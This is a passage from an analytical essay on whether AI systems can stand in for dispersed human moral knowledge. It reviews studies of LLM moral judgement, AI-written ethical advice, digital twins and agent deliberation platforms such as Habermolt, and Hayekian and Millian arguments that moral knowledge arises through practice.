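| Closed the lift before an elderly neighbour / an elderly mosquito could get in | −2.36 / 1.22 | −3.47 / −3.28 |
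| Always pays off debts before buying things for themselves / food for their children | 2.56 / −0.32 | 3.70 / 3.81 |
| Broke / took the hand of a wounded combatant to gain information | −2.30 / −1.16 | −3.94 / −2.59 |

In the first three rows, people's judgments changed and the model's barely did. In the last, the model's judgment changed slightly more than people's. Newer and larger models may well judge the beard and mosquito cases correctly, and people also disagreed widely about some of the odder sentences. But the errors matter because the moral knowledge problem concerns cases where one detail changes what somebody ought to do. A model may fail on those cases, and its average over 464 familiar scenarios would hardly show it.

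Schröder and colleagues also report an argument by Harding and others that researchers who must check a simulation against human answers might as well use the human answers. This is too strong as a general rule, since a check on a small sample can justify many more predictions. The argument has more force when the cases keep changing, because a central body that had to consult the people on the spot about every new kind of case would still depend on their knowledge.

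### Advice that people rate highly

In two later studies, Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate moral advice and explanations. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes both. In one, 501 people compared a GPT model's explanations with other people's, and rated the model's as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. In the other, 900 people rated replies to 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. GPT-4o's replies scored higher than Appiah's on almost every measure, though not significantly higher on nuance.

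People may prefer language models' moral evaluations partly because the models write smoothly. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) found that a sample of 299 American adults preferred GPT-4's moral evaluations to ones written by undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that style explains the preference.

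Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried to remove this advantage. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes how they gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate and had it answer 20 dilemmas from his column. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the raters were 18 ethics experts (four pastors, a rabbi and 13 academics), 69 business students and 100 people recruited online. None of them knew who had written which answer. This time the result was roughly a tie, which fits the idea that style produces some of the lead, although the studies used different models and raters.

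These comparisons also leave out most of what a person on the spot would know. Appiah has never met the people who write to him, and he, the model and the raters all rely on the same letter. If the writer omits the most important fact, nobody in the study can notice. The results show that a model can compete with a distinguished adviser who knows only what the letter says, but they don't test Hayek's argument about the advantage of knowing the circumstances first-hand.

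According to Scientific American, Dillion and colleagues wrote that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The ratings cannot establish this because they show only that readers approve of the advice, and readers can approve of bad advice.

### Finding mistakes without an answer key

There is no agreed list of correct answers to moral dilemmas, but researchers can find some of a model's mistakes without one. If a model recommends opposite actions in the same case, at least one recommendation is wrong, unless either action would be acceptable, and then the model's output should state that.

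*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4o the trolley problem 1,000 times. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one. The model said to pull the lever 41.5% of the time and not to pull it 30.7% of the time. In most of the other runs, it gave no clear answer. If two people asked it for advice, there would be about a 25% chance that one would be told to pull the lever and the other not to. Another OpenAI model, o1-mini, gave very different advice, saying to pull the lever 99.2% of the time. In a variant where the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge, GPT-4o never said to push him, while o1-mini said to push him 40.1% of the time. Both models date from 2024, and later ones may be more consistent.

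Some inconsistencies come from the wording of the question. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which several models had a yes–no bias that people did not share. A model that leans towards "no" will discourage both someone who asks "Should I report my colleague?" and someone who asks "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", so its advice depends on the phrasing. The models also showed a stronger omission bias than people, who already tend to prefer doing nothing. This human tendency may be a mistake, and a model trained on human records can reproduce it and make it worse.

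A model could pass every test of consistency and still be wrong. Better evidence would come from cases where later events help show whether its answer was right. For instance, researchers could ask nurses and a model to predict which patients will be glad, a week later, that someone told them the truth, and then ask the patients. This would compare the model with people who were present, but it would test only part of the nurses' judgement, because what a patient is glad to have heard may differ from what they were owed.

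### Whose verdicts the models reproduce

A system that gives moral advice to everyone should not simply reproduce the views of the people who write most of the text. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues put questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, to GPT models. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less the models' answers resembled those of its people (a correlation of about −0.70). In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2025), Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested 19 models on dilemmas in more than 100 languages and found that how well they matched human preferences varied considerably by language.

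Dillion and colleagues, by contrast, reported that GPT-4o agreed well with people in various cultures. The findings may be compatible, because high overall agreement shows little about whether a model captures what is distinctive about a place. Suppose people in two countries give the same answer to 90 of 100 moral questions. A model that always gives the first country's answer will agree with the second 90% of the time but miss every difference between them. Schröder and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models failed to reproduce cultural differences even when told what kind of person to imitate.

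Models can also exaggerate a view that most people hold only weakly. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected about 40 million decisions from around the world about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares these decisions with GPT-4's. Each score is the difference between how often two kinds of person or animal are spared, so 0.6 means a split of roughly 80 to 20.

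| Preference for sparing | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over animals | 0.6 | Above 0.9 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| People obeying the law over people breaking it | 0.3 | 0.6 |

People spared women slightly more often than men, at about 55 to 45, while GPT-4 did so at about 70 to 30. A model can exaggerate a majority preference in this way just by favouring the most likely answer. If it always gave the majority's answer, it would turn 55 to 45 into 100 to 0. It would be right about what most people think but would omit the views of the others, some of whom may know something that the majority does not.

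### What the records leave out

Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data come mostly from rich, Western, educated populations and exclude experiments they could not express in text. Records of moral behavior have similar gaps. Newspapers report a nurse who harms a patient, but hardly anyone writes about a nurse who waits outside a door until a family has finished talking. When people describe a decision, they often write down the reasons they can state, which may not be the reasons they acted on.

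The Cosmos Institute makes a more fundamental objection with the example of a bank manager. When a local business owner asks her for more time to repay a loan, she senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and differences from earlier meetings, though she could not list these cues. The bank might train a model on such meetings, but somebody must first decide what to record, and that decision is part of the judgement the model was supposed to learn. That person might keep the transcript, the accounts and the outcome of the loan, but leave out the handshake and the pauses.

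This is a good argument against training a model on forms and spreadsheets. It is weaker against video, which would capture the handshake even if nobody thought it was important. Models can also find features that no expert had in mind. In 2018, researchers at Google reported that a neural network could predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye specialists did not know how to do. The bank manager's attention is selective too, and her training and her bank's forms partly determine what she notices.

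Even with video, someone must still choose what to count as success. Google's researchers already knew each patient's sex, but the bank's files would not show whether it was fair to call in a loan. The files could show whether each loan was repaid, but even that gives only partial information. Suppose 100 owners ask for more time and the manager refuses 30. The bank finds out whether the other 70 repay, but never whether the 30 would have. If she wrongly distrusts people who avoid her eye and always refuses them, the records will contain no one who avoided her eye and repaid, and so no evidence from which a model could learn that she is mistaken.

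Pomerleau had a related problem with rare cases when he trained his van. A competent driver stays in the lane, so the film contained no examples of how to get back into it. He fixed this by shifting the camera pictures as if the van had drifted and calculating the steering needed to recover. Records of people with good judgement will likewise contain few examples of them recovering from a serious moral mistake, but we can't calculate the missing examples, such as the right thing to say to a patient after telling him too much.

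A defender can reply that all these gaps shrink as data become larger and more varied, and there is some evidence for this. A version of Centaur built in the same way from a smaller Llama model predicted people's behavior less reliably in unfamiliar experiments, which suggests that models predict better when they have already learned from a broader range of material. Binz and colleagues plan to add images and other kinds of data, more areas of psychology and details about each participant. Developers can also commission text in languages that are scarce online. The over-representation of some populations is largely a problem of effort and money.

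More data will help less with conduct that people do not want recorded. If a hospital put a camera over every bed, a patient might not ask the nurse whether he was dying. Data is also limited because, as Robson points out, trivial facts can matter in combination. Thirty details, each present or absent, can combine in more than a billion ways. A model does not need examples of them all, because most details do not change one another's significance. But any collection will have few examples of the unusual combinations that do matter, and those are often the cases in which a person on the spot has the greatest advantage.

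### When people learn from the model

People's moral views increasingly depend on the models that learn from them, contrary to the assumption made so far. People consult a model, their views shift, and developers train the next model partly on what those people write and prefer.

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports an early experiment in which 1,851 Americans read a trolley dilemma with advice either for or against sacrificing one life to save five. ChatGPT had written arguments for both sides. The advice swayed people's judgements either way, even when they knew a chatbot had written it, and they underestimated its influence. The researchers analysed only the 767 people who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice, so the size of the effect in the whole population is uncertain.

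*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models what happens when such influence runs in both directions. One AI system and N − 1 users try to estimate the same quantity. The users make their own observations, tell the AI what they believe, and receive a combined estimate in return. The AI gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂.

The trouble is that users treat the AI's answer as independent evidence when it partly consists of their own earlier beliefs. If every user starts with one unit of confidence, the AI collects (N − 1)λ₁ units from them and each user takes back a share λ₂. One trip round the loop therefore returns

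g = (N − 1)λ₁λ₂

units to each user, who counts them as new. If g is 0.9, the echoes fade and add up to at most ten times the original confidence. If g is 1.1, each echo is larger than the last and the total grows without limit, so that early errors outweigh any later evidence. In the researchers' numerical simulations, beliefs approached the truth when g was 0.9 and settled on a false value in every run when it was 1.1. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 on both sides are enough to cross the threshold.

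The threshold is low because the model leaves out most of what might correct an error. Users do not talk to one another, the AI has no other source of information, and nobody realises that it is repeating users' own opinions back to them. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and independent sources of AI capability as counteracting forces, and note that trust in each person's opinion tends to fall as a group grows. The model also assumes that people are estimating a true value. Those who doubt that moral questions have true answers can still draw the weaker conclusion that people would become very confident in a shared view without gaining any reason for it.

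In a second simulation, one hundred copies of a small language model gave opinions in text on controversial topics from an internet forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy, which the rest treated as an expert, summarised their opinions and sent the summary back to them. The opinions varied at first but converged near one end of the scale over repeated rounds. This is weak evidence about people, because the researchers told the models how much to trust the expert, and language models may defer more easily than people do.

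To study real behaviour, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure of diversity is based on the size of the smallest branch that contains two concepts picked at random. In a tree of a million concepts, a set would score 0.5 if the smallest branch containing any two of its concepts held 1,000 concepts, and 1 if its concepts were wholly unrelated.

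The researchers concentrated on concepts related to morality, politics and religion. The diversity of these concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. They then looked for sudden changes in the trend when a new version of a model replaced an old one. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates they could test. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures indicated a loss of diversity after an update, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

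The results suggest that model updates affect what people write, but not that a feedback loop is the reason. A new version might answer differently for reasons unrelated to its training on human data, and people might adjust their requests in response. People may also make narrower requests because they have learned what the chatbot is good for, not because their beliefs have narrowed. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, say they are not certain why the drops occurred, and want randomised experiments.

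Experiments on writing give firmer evidence for one half of the loop, in which models influence people. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant set up to favour one side. They were more likely to argue for that side, and their opinions in a later survey had shifted towards it too. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2023) found that essays became more alike when people wrote them with a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, but not when they used the basic version. In a 2025 study of 118 people from India and the United States, Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues found that AI suggestions led Indian participants towards Western styles of writing.

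Even a small shared influence would greatly reduce what a central body could learn by consulting more people. If n people's errors have an average correlation ρ with one another, their average opinion is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

people whose errors are independent. When ρ is 0.01, a million people are worth about 100 independent ones, and 10,000 people are worth about 99. The million interviews that an AI system could conduct would then add almost nothing to the first 10,000, at least for questions on which the answers are averaged. They could still turn up rare facts, such as a bus route that only one person knows.

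AI companies could limit the damage by using their records of who discussed a subject with their models. They could give those people's opinions on the subject less weight in training, or compare them with the opinions of people who hadn't discussed it with a model. They could also randomly vary what a model says and measure how much users' views change. These methods all depend on some people still making decisions without the model. If every nurse on a ward consults the model before answering a patient, the ward's records will soon contain few decisions that could show where the model is wrong.

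## AI agents that deliberate on a person's behalf

An AI representative is an agent that states opinions or votes for a particular person who is absent. It starts from what that person has said, whereas a model that learns from everybody's records tends to miss what distinguishes one person from another. Designers also hope it will save people time. At the Habermas Machine's 15 minutes per question, taking part in deliberation on 1,000 questions a year would take a person 250 hours. *Habermolt* points out that AI mediation speeds up the mediator but leaves participants with as much to read and write as before. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent could join technical discussions its owner has not studied for, or discussions that use information a government cannot show the public.

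If a stored profile were enough to represent someone's views on a new question, the moral knowledge problem would look like a problem of storage and retrieval. A central body could interview everyone once and consult the profiles whenever it had a decision to make. This would work only if people's past statements largely determine what they would say about new questions.

### What counts as faithful

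The obvious standard is that the agent should write exactly what the person would have written. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that matching people's words is both too strict and too lax. It is too strict because different wording often makes no difference to the decision. It is too lax because a small departure early in a discussion can change how everyone else replies, so that errors grow. They define faithfulness by the outcome instead. An agent represents someone faithfully if it leads the group to a result as good as the one the person would have produced. In simplified form, an agent's unfaithfulness is the largest value of

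|expected payoff with the person − expected payoff with the agent|

across the decision procedures under consideration, where the payoff measures how much participants like the result.

Jarrett and colleagues tested whether language models could stand in for participants, using data from the Habermas Machine experiments that covered 2,290 people and 1,662 discussions. They trained models to write the critique each participant would make of the group's draft statement, then gave the machine these imitations instead of the real critiques. In discussions not used for training, participants' predicted agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all, even when imitations replaced every critique. In one case, a participant had worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. A larger model made the same point in its critique, while a smaller one endorsed the draft.

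This task was easier than speaking from a stored profile because the models could read the opinion the person had just written on the same question. The researchers also used software to estimate how much people would agree with the results. They accept that human endorsement would be better evidence, and they recommend using such agents to simulate decisions, not to replace people in real ones.

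Defining faithfulness by the outcome can hide an agent's omissions. When the researchers replaced only one person's critique, it made little difference which model wrote the replacement, probably because the machine tends to disregard outlying critiques. An agent for the minibus driver on Mill Lane could therefore leave out his route and still pass as faithful, since the machine might have disregarded his critique anyway. The test used only one procedure, but comparing outcomes under many, including some where his point would have affected the result, would expose the omission.

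### Familiar questions

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each on their life stories and views on society. A language model then answered questions as each person would. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and its main test is 150 questions from the long-running US General Social Survey. The researchers removed questions that substantially overlapped with the interview.

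| Method of prediction | Answers that matched the person's |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always choosing the commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic details | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

People often fail to repeat their own answers, so 79.5% is a sensible benchmark. Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives an impressive 92%, but always choosing the commonest answer would score 75% by the same calculation, without any knowledge of the individual. A fairer measure is how much of the distance between those two methods the model covers:

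(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.67.

With the interview alone, it covers half, which is substantial, and only part of that comes from looking answers up. In their interviews, people state the answer to about one question in ten and give some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

The profiles did not help to predict what people did with real money. In five economic games, such as one where a player decides how much to share with somebody else, the model's average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers and 0.27 with demographic details alone. Guessing the average choice gave an error of 0.28. People's accounts of themselves predicted their other opinions better than their conduct, which suggests that an interview may not capture tacit knowledge.

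### New questions

Survey researchers have published decades of answers to many General Social Survey questions, so a model may have learned which answers go together. An AI agent representing someone, however, would often face questions that nobody has asked before.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the best available test of such questions. A "digital twin" here is a language model given one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. In the original test, on familiar kinds of question, the twins' accuracy was 72%, which is 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies with the same people, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and compared their answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes.

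The study measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The study also measured the correlation between twins' and people's answers to each question, which shows how well the twins' answers reflect differences between people.

| What the model had about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
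|---|---|---|
| No model (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Nearly all of the twins' accuracy came from the model's general expectations about people. Using the 500 answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 over using demographic details alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The answers did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation among people. The twins did worse than average on political questions and on questions where one answer is more socially respectable, and many moral questions are of both kinds.

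A pollster who wants only an average might not mind if digital twins misrepresent individuals, because randomly reassigning the twins' answers among the participants would not change the average. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, use this point to explain why twins can reproduce an experiment's average result while providing little information about which individuals differ from it. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also finds that low average error does not prove that a model reflects the individual. An AI representative has to reflect the individual, because its purpose is to state what one person thinks.

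Park and colleagues' better results may reflect a better model, richer profiles or more familiar questions. Their simulations agreed more often with the real person than with a model that knew nothing about the person, whereas Peng and colleagues' twins agreed more often with the uninformed model. Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with little improvement. They also trained a conventional statistical program on the profiles and up to 650 other participants' answers to each new question, but its correlation stayed below 0.29. The profiles may therefore contain little information relevant to the new questions, in which case a better model would not help much, although the program might have found more with a larger training sample.

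### Following a change of mind

People may change their opinions during a discussion. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a sample of the public, give them information and time to discuss it, and survey them again. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) examined three large deliberative polls and found that participants' opinions changed relative to one another instead of all shifting together. An agent given everyone's starting opinions, and even the size of the average shift, could still be wrong about its own user's final opinion.

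In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) built AI agents from the survey records of 498 respondents and compared them with a real deliberative poll, which South Korea held in 2017 on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how they changed.

The same researchers ran simulated debates on other policy questions with invented citizens. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides over three rounds, and they appeared to be responding to one another's arguments. But when each agent could see only its own earlier remarks, the groups' final positions were nearly the same for five of the six models tested. A one-line reminder of each agent's starting position sharply reduced the switching. If agents for the residents of Mill Lane changed their minds after reading about the minibus,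 the residents might well have done the same, but the agents' behaviour would be poor evidence of it.

Anthis and colleagues had 746 Americans divide a budget among four priorities on topics such as AI and privacy, using three methods. Participants rated their satisfaction at an average of 7.6 out of 10 when they joined a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 when they sent an agent that had just interviewed them on the topic, and 6.1 when they gave their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy. They generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one participant felt the agent had been "steamrolled".

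Participants' preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion themselves and 13.9 when an agent joined for them. Some of this movement may be ordinary inconsistency, since the comparison did not include people who answered twice without a discussion in between. But if any of it was a real change of mind, an agent could represent someone accurately at the start of a discussion and be out of date by the end.

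An agent's influence also depended on things unrelated to what its user knew. In 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people, the final budget was closer to a person's wishes if their agent was told to write more or cooperate less. Agents that spoke later or were built on Claude also had more influence. Stating exact figures helped more than exaggerating them, so at least this kind of misreporting gave agents no advantage.

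### What happened on Habermolt

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate on their users' behalf. Each agent chats with its user and saves what it judges important in a text file, which serves as its memory. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it considers its memory sufficient. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences, may propose a group statement, and ranks all the proposed statements. The Schulze method then picks the winning statement, as in the Habermas Machine. Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them on the topic. By May 2026 the site had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

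The designers tested whether the agents expressed distinct views by measuring how similar the opinions in each deliberation were. They used the same kind of numerical text comparison as the Habermas Machine researchers, in which a perfect match scores 1. The average similarity was 0.745 for 766 opinions that agents wrote from memory and 0.649 for 33 that they wrote after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were about as similar (0.747) as those written from memory.

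Agents with longer profiles wrote opinions that were slightly more similar to the others' (the correlation between profile length and similarity was +0.15).

*Habermolt* suggests that agents express the model's usual view of a topic instead of what they know about their users. The designers told agents to admit when a profile gave no clear signal, but also banned hedging phrases. Many profiles may simply have contained too little information. The designers counted a memory as substantial if it had at least 200 characters, or about 35 words.

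Users are supposed to catch their agents' mistakes, and a weekly email invites them to review something their agent has done. Of the 91 users with an opinion written by an agent hosted on the site, only 8 ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. In the few recorded complaints, some users toned down claims that were too strong, such as by changing "essential" to "supporting", and others added considerations that the agent had left out. One user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded this in its rewrite but still concluded in favour of world government, and the user gave up. Correcting an agent's memory affects only what it writes in future, so the mistake can remain in deliberations it has already joined.

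These results are consistent with a stored profile leaving out much of what a person would say about a new topic, but they are far from proving it. Thirty-three opinions is a small number. The users chose to join, and those who asked for an interview on a topic probably had more to say about it. The two sets of opinions may also come from different deliberations, some more divisive than others.

Similarity of wording is a poor measure of accuracy. Agents representing people who agree should write similar opinions, while an agent that invented opinions at random would write distinctive ones. Nobody compared the agents' opinions with what their users would have written themselves. An interview may also help people form the view it records, as the evidence on constructed answers suggests.

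### Statements that people recognise and statements they can use

The designers also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using the opinions from ten deliberations. Two language models judged whether each agent's user would prefer the resulting statement to a baseline that a single model had written from all the opinions. The two models also scored how ready the statement was to act on, from 1 for a pure principle ("We must prioritise ethical AI") to 5 for a drafted policy. Three of the ten methods are shown below.

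| Method | Preferred to baseline (GPT judge / Claude judge) | Ready to act on (GPT judge / Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Agents write and rank statements, as on the site | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model writes, with instructions to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

The designers conclude that no method does best on both measures. A statement that everyone recognises has to stay close to what they already share, which makes it vague. Once it names who must do what by when, it is likely to include something some of them reject. One remedy the designers suggest is to have a model rewrite the winning statement more specifically.

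The trade-off is plausible, but its size depends heavily on which model is the judge. The specific statements lost badly to the baseline when the GPT model judged them, but beat it 87% of the time when the Claude model did, almost as often as the site's own method. Ten deliberations are too few to settle which judge is right, and the designers did not ask the users.

A stored profile is also likely to fail on specifics. The minibus driver's profile might show that he cares about disabled people, which would be enough for his agent to endorse a promise of access for all. But to object to closing Mill Lane between eight and nine in the morning, the agent would need his timetable, which nobody interviewing him about his values would have had a reason to ask for.

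### A better test

Researchers could test the storage idea by recruiting 600 people at random and interviewing each for two hours about their life and values. Three months later, they would pick five decisions that had since come up where the participants live or work, so that neither the interviews nor the model's training could have covered them. Each person would privately rank the options for each decision, and an agent would rank the same options using only the person's stored profile. For a random half of the participants, a second agent would rank them using both the profile and a new interview with the person on the topic.

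Most participants would then discuss the decisions in groups of five and rank the options again, while their agents held separate discussions that the participants could not see. A control group would rank the options twice without any discussion. Another would do the interview but not the discussion, because talking to an AI model can change people's views. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), individual views on policy moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for one set of questions and 1.30 points for another.

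The researchers would compare each agent's ranking with its own user's, before and after the discussions. To show that a match reflected the individual, an agent would have to match its user's ranking better than an agent given only demographic details, and better than another group member's agent. Participants would also rate the people's and the agents' decisions without knowing which were which. This would apply Jarrett and colleagues' definition with human judges. The researchers would also list the facts that changed someone's mind in the human discussions and count how many came up in the agents' discussions.

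The study would need roughly 1,250 independent rankings for each method to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 75% agreement. Three hundred people ranking five decisions each would supply 1,500, though rankings from the same person are not fully independent.

If agents with only a stored profile matched people nearly as well as people matched themselves, even after discussion, storage and retrieval would be enough for decisions of this kind. If only the agents with new interviews did well, a central body would have to keep interviewing people, who would save much less time. If the agents matched their users before the discussions but not afterwards, language models might be bad at predicting persuasion. We would also expect this result if the generation thesis is true and moral knowledge arises through choice, practice and conflict, because that knowledge could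 not have been in anyone's profile beforehand.

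## The reply that moral knowledge is made by living with choices

The generation thesis is the main reply to the methods described so far because it concerns the last of the four obstacles. A central body cannot collect knowledge that does not exist yet, however many people it asks. The thesis began in economics, where several writers made claims of very different strength in similar words.

### From discovery to creation in economics

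Hayek put forward a mild version of this argument in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a lecture he gave in German in 1968. He pointed out that nobody would hold a contest if they already knew who would win. Similarly, competition between firms is worth its considerable cost only because nobody knows in advance what it will reveal. People even have to discover through competition what belongs on the list of goods, which Lange took as given. Competition also brings out skills that people could not report to a government office. Much of what they know is an ability to spot opportunities, which they can use only when they can learn from prices what others want.

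To "discover" something usually means to find what was already there, and Hayek seems to have used the word in that sense. He conceded in the same lecture that an economy would produce more than the market does if everything anyone knew or could find out were available in one place and fed into a computer. He objected that nobody knew how to do this. An AI enthusiast could answer that somebody might soon work out how.

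Don Lavoie gave a reason to doubt it in a 1986 paper, excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2022). He argued that there are almost infinitely many technically possible ways to make a product but far fewer economical ones, and that without prices, producers would find the economical ones only by a bizarre accident. He called the knowledge that markets convey "inarticulate". In his foreword to the Mercatus Center edition of Lavoie's *National Economic Planning* (1985), Christopher Coyne goes further and credits the market process with generating the knowledge of what to produce and how. Lavoie, who had a degree in computer science, did not expect greater intelligence to change this. In a passage quoted by Econlib, he wrote that even supercomputers with superhuman abilities would achieve more by competing than by following a single plan.

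Kirzner (1984), in *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem*, described a kind of ignorance that nobody can plan to remove, because the people who have it don't know that they have it. Someone looking for a colleague's telephone number, for example, may not realize that it is on a list beside the phone, that she is the wrong person to call, or that she is in the same room. Kirzner thought people overcome such ignorance through alertness, a readiness to notice what they were not looking for, and that the prospect of profit encourages it. In one of his stories, which the Cosmos Institute retells, a mother pays five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child, then sees that it is only marbles in a clear container, which she could have put together in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but had never connected them. An AI system with a list of what was in her kitchen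 might have done so, which suggests that a lack of alertness is a smaller barrier than a lack of knowledge that exists nowhere.

In *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*, a short note of 1982, the American economist James Buchanan argued that people form their preferences by choosing, rather than bringing a complete set to market and acting on it. Since they do not know what they will choose until they take part, he argued, even an omniscient designer could not know it, and so could not reproduce the outcome of free exchange.

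This argument is too hasty, because a woman may not know until the waiter arrives that she will order the fish, while her husband has known since they booked the table. Buchanan assumes that free will rules out such foreknowledge, which many philosophers would dispute. In *Reader's Forum*, where Buchanan's note appeared, the economist Mario Rizzo argued instead that if the starting conditions settled the outcome, time would add nothing and the outcome should have existed from the first day. But the positions of the planets today settle the dates of next century's eclipses, and those eclipses have not happened yet. Buchanan may still be right that no one can predict people's choices in practice, which is a much weaker claim than that doing so is logically impossible. The digital twins in Peng and colleagues' study, for example, did little to distinguish one person's answers to new questions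 from another's.

According to the Cosmos Institute, Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. The Institute concludes that the product partly created the desire for it. But Morita had already noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach and playing music in their cars, so there was evidence of the desire before the launch. Sony could also have lent a prototype to fifty people for a week and then interviewed them. The story supports Hayek's view that people often learn what they want by trying things. Buchanan's argument requires that nobody could have known earlier, which the story does not show.

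### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill applied a similar idea to morals a century before Hayek's lecture. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that people should be free to try "different experiments of living", as long as they do not harm others, because the worth of a way of life has to be proved in practice. His own life included such an experiment. His father brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good, and trained him to work for reforms that would spread it. At 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all those reforms happened at once, and realised that he would not. He fell into a long depression and recovered partly by reading Wordsworth's poetry. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in a 1991 essay that this experience was evidence against Bentham's theory, which had no proper place for the feelings that had restored him. But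 it was evidence from one man, and overwork might explain his collapse just as well.

The American philosopher John Dewey thought value judgements were hypotheses that people test by acting on them. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he discussed Charles Lamb's comic tale about the origin of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners taste the meat and enjoy it, and people start burning down houses whenever they want more. Their mistake is to value the meal without considering what they destroy to get it, and they can correct this by paying attention to what happens. Dewey therefore thought people could learn what is worth wanting, as well as how to get it.

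In "Rationalism in Politics" (1947), the English political philosopher Michael Oakeshott distinguished technical knowledge, which a cookery book can contain, from practical knowledge, which a cook acquires only by working alongside someone who already has it. He thought that cookery books summarise what cooks have already learned to do, and that moral ideals similarly summarise a community's way of living. If so, a central body that collected everyone's stated principles would have the summaries but lack the practical knowledge behind them. But Oakeshott's argument mostly concerns tacit knowledge, and a system that learned from a great deal of conduct would be learning somewhat as an apprentice does.

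Anderson's later study, "Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress" (2014), examines Britain's abolition of slavery. Good arguments against slavery had been available for decades, but the people who profited from it had strong reasons to discount them. Anderson argues that open conflict succeeded where argument alone could not, because it made it harder for the powerful to ignore the claims of people they had not thought worth consulting. Abolitionists organised petitions and sugar boycotts, former slaves testified about their lives, and enslaved people rebelled, most dramatically in Jamaica in 1831.

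Emancipation also tested the prediction by slavery's defenders that freed people would not work without compulsion. After the last restrictions ended in 1838, many freed people in Jamaica left the plantations to farm their own plots, and sugar production fell. The planters took this as proof that emancipation had failed, but those who had left saw working for themselves as the purpose of freedom. In *Reader's Forum*, the economist Karen Vaughn explains that such disputes last because moral ideas have "a very nebulous reality test", whereas a technical idea either works or doesn't. She adds that a society accepts its ideas as a bundle, so its survival does not show which of them were good.

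### Three claims about practice

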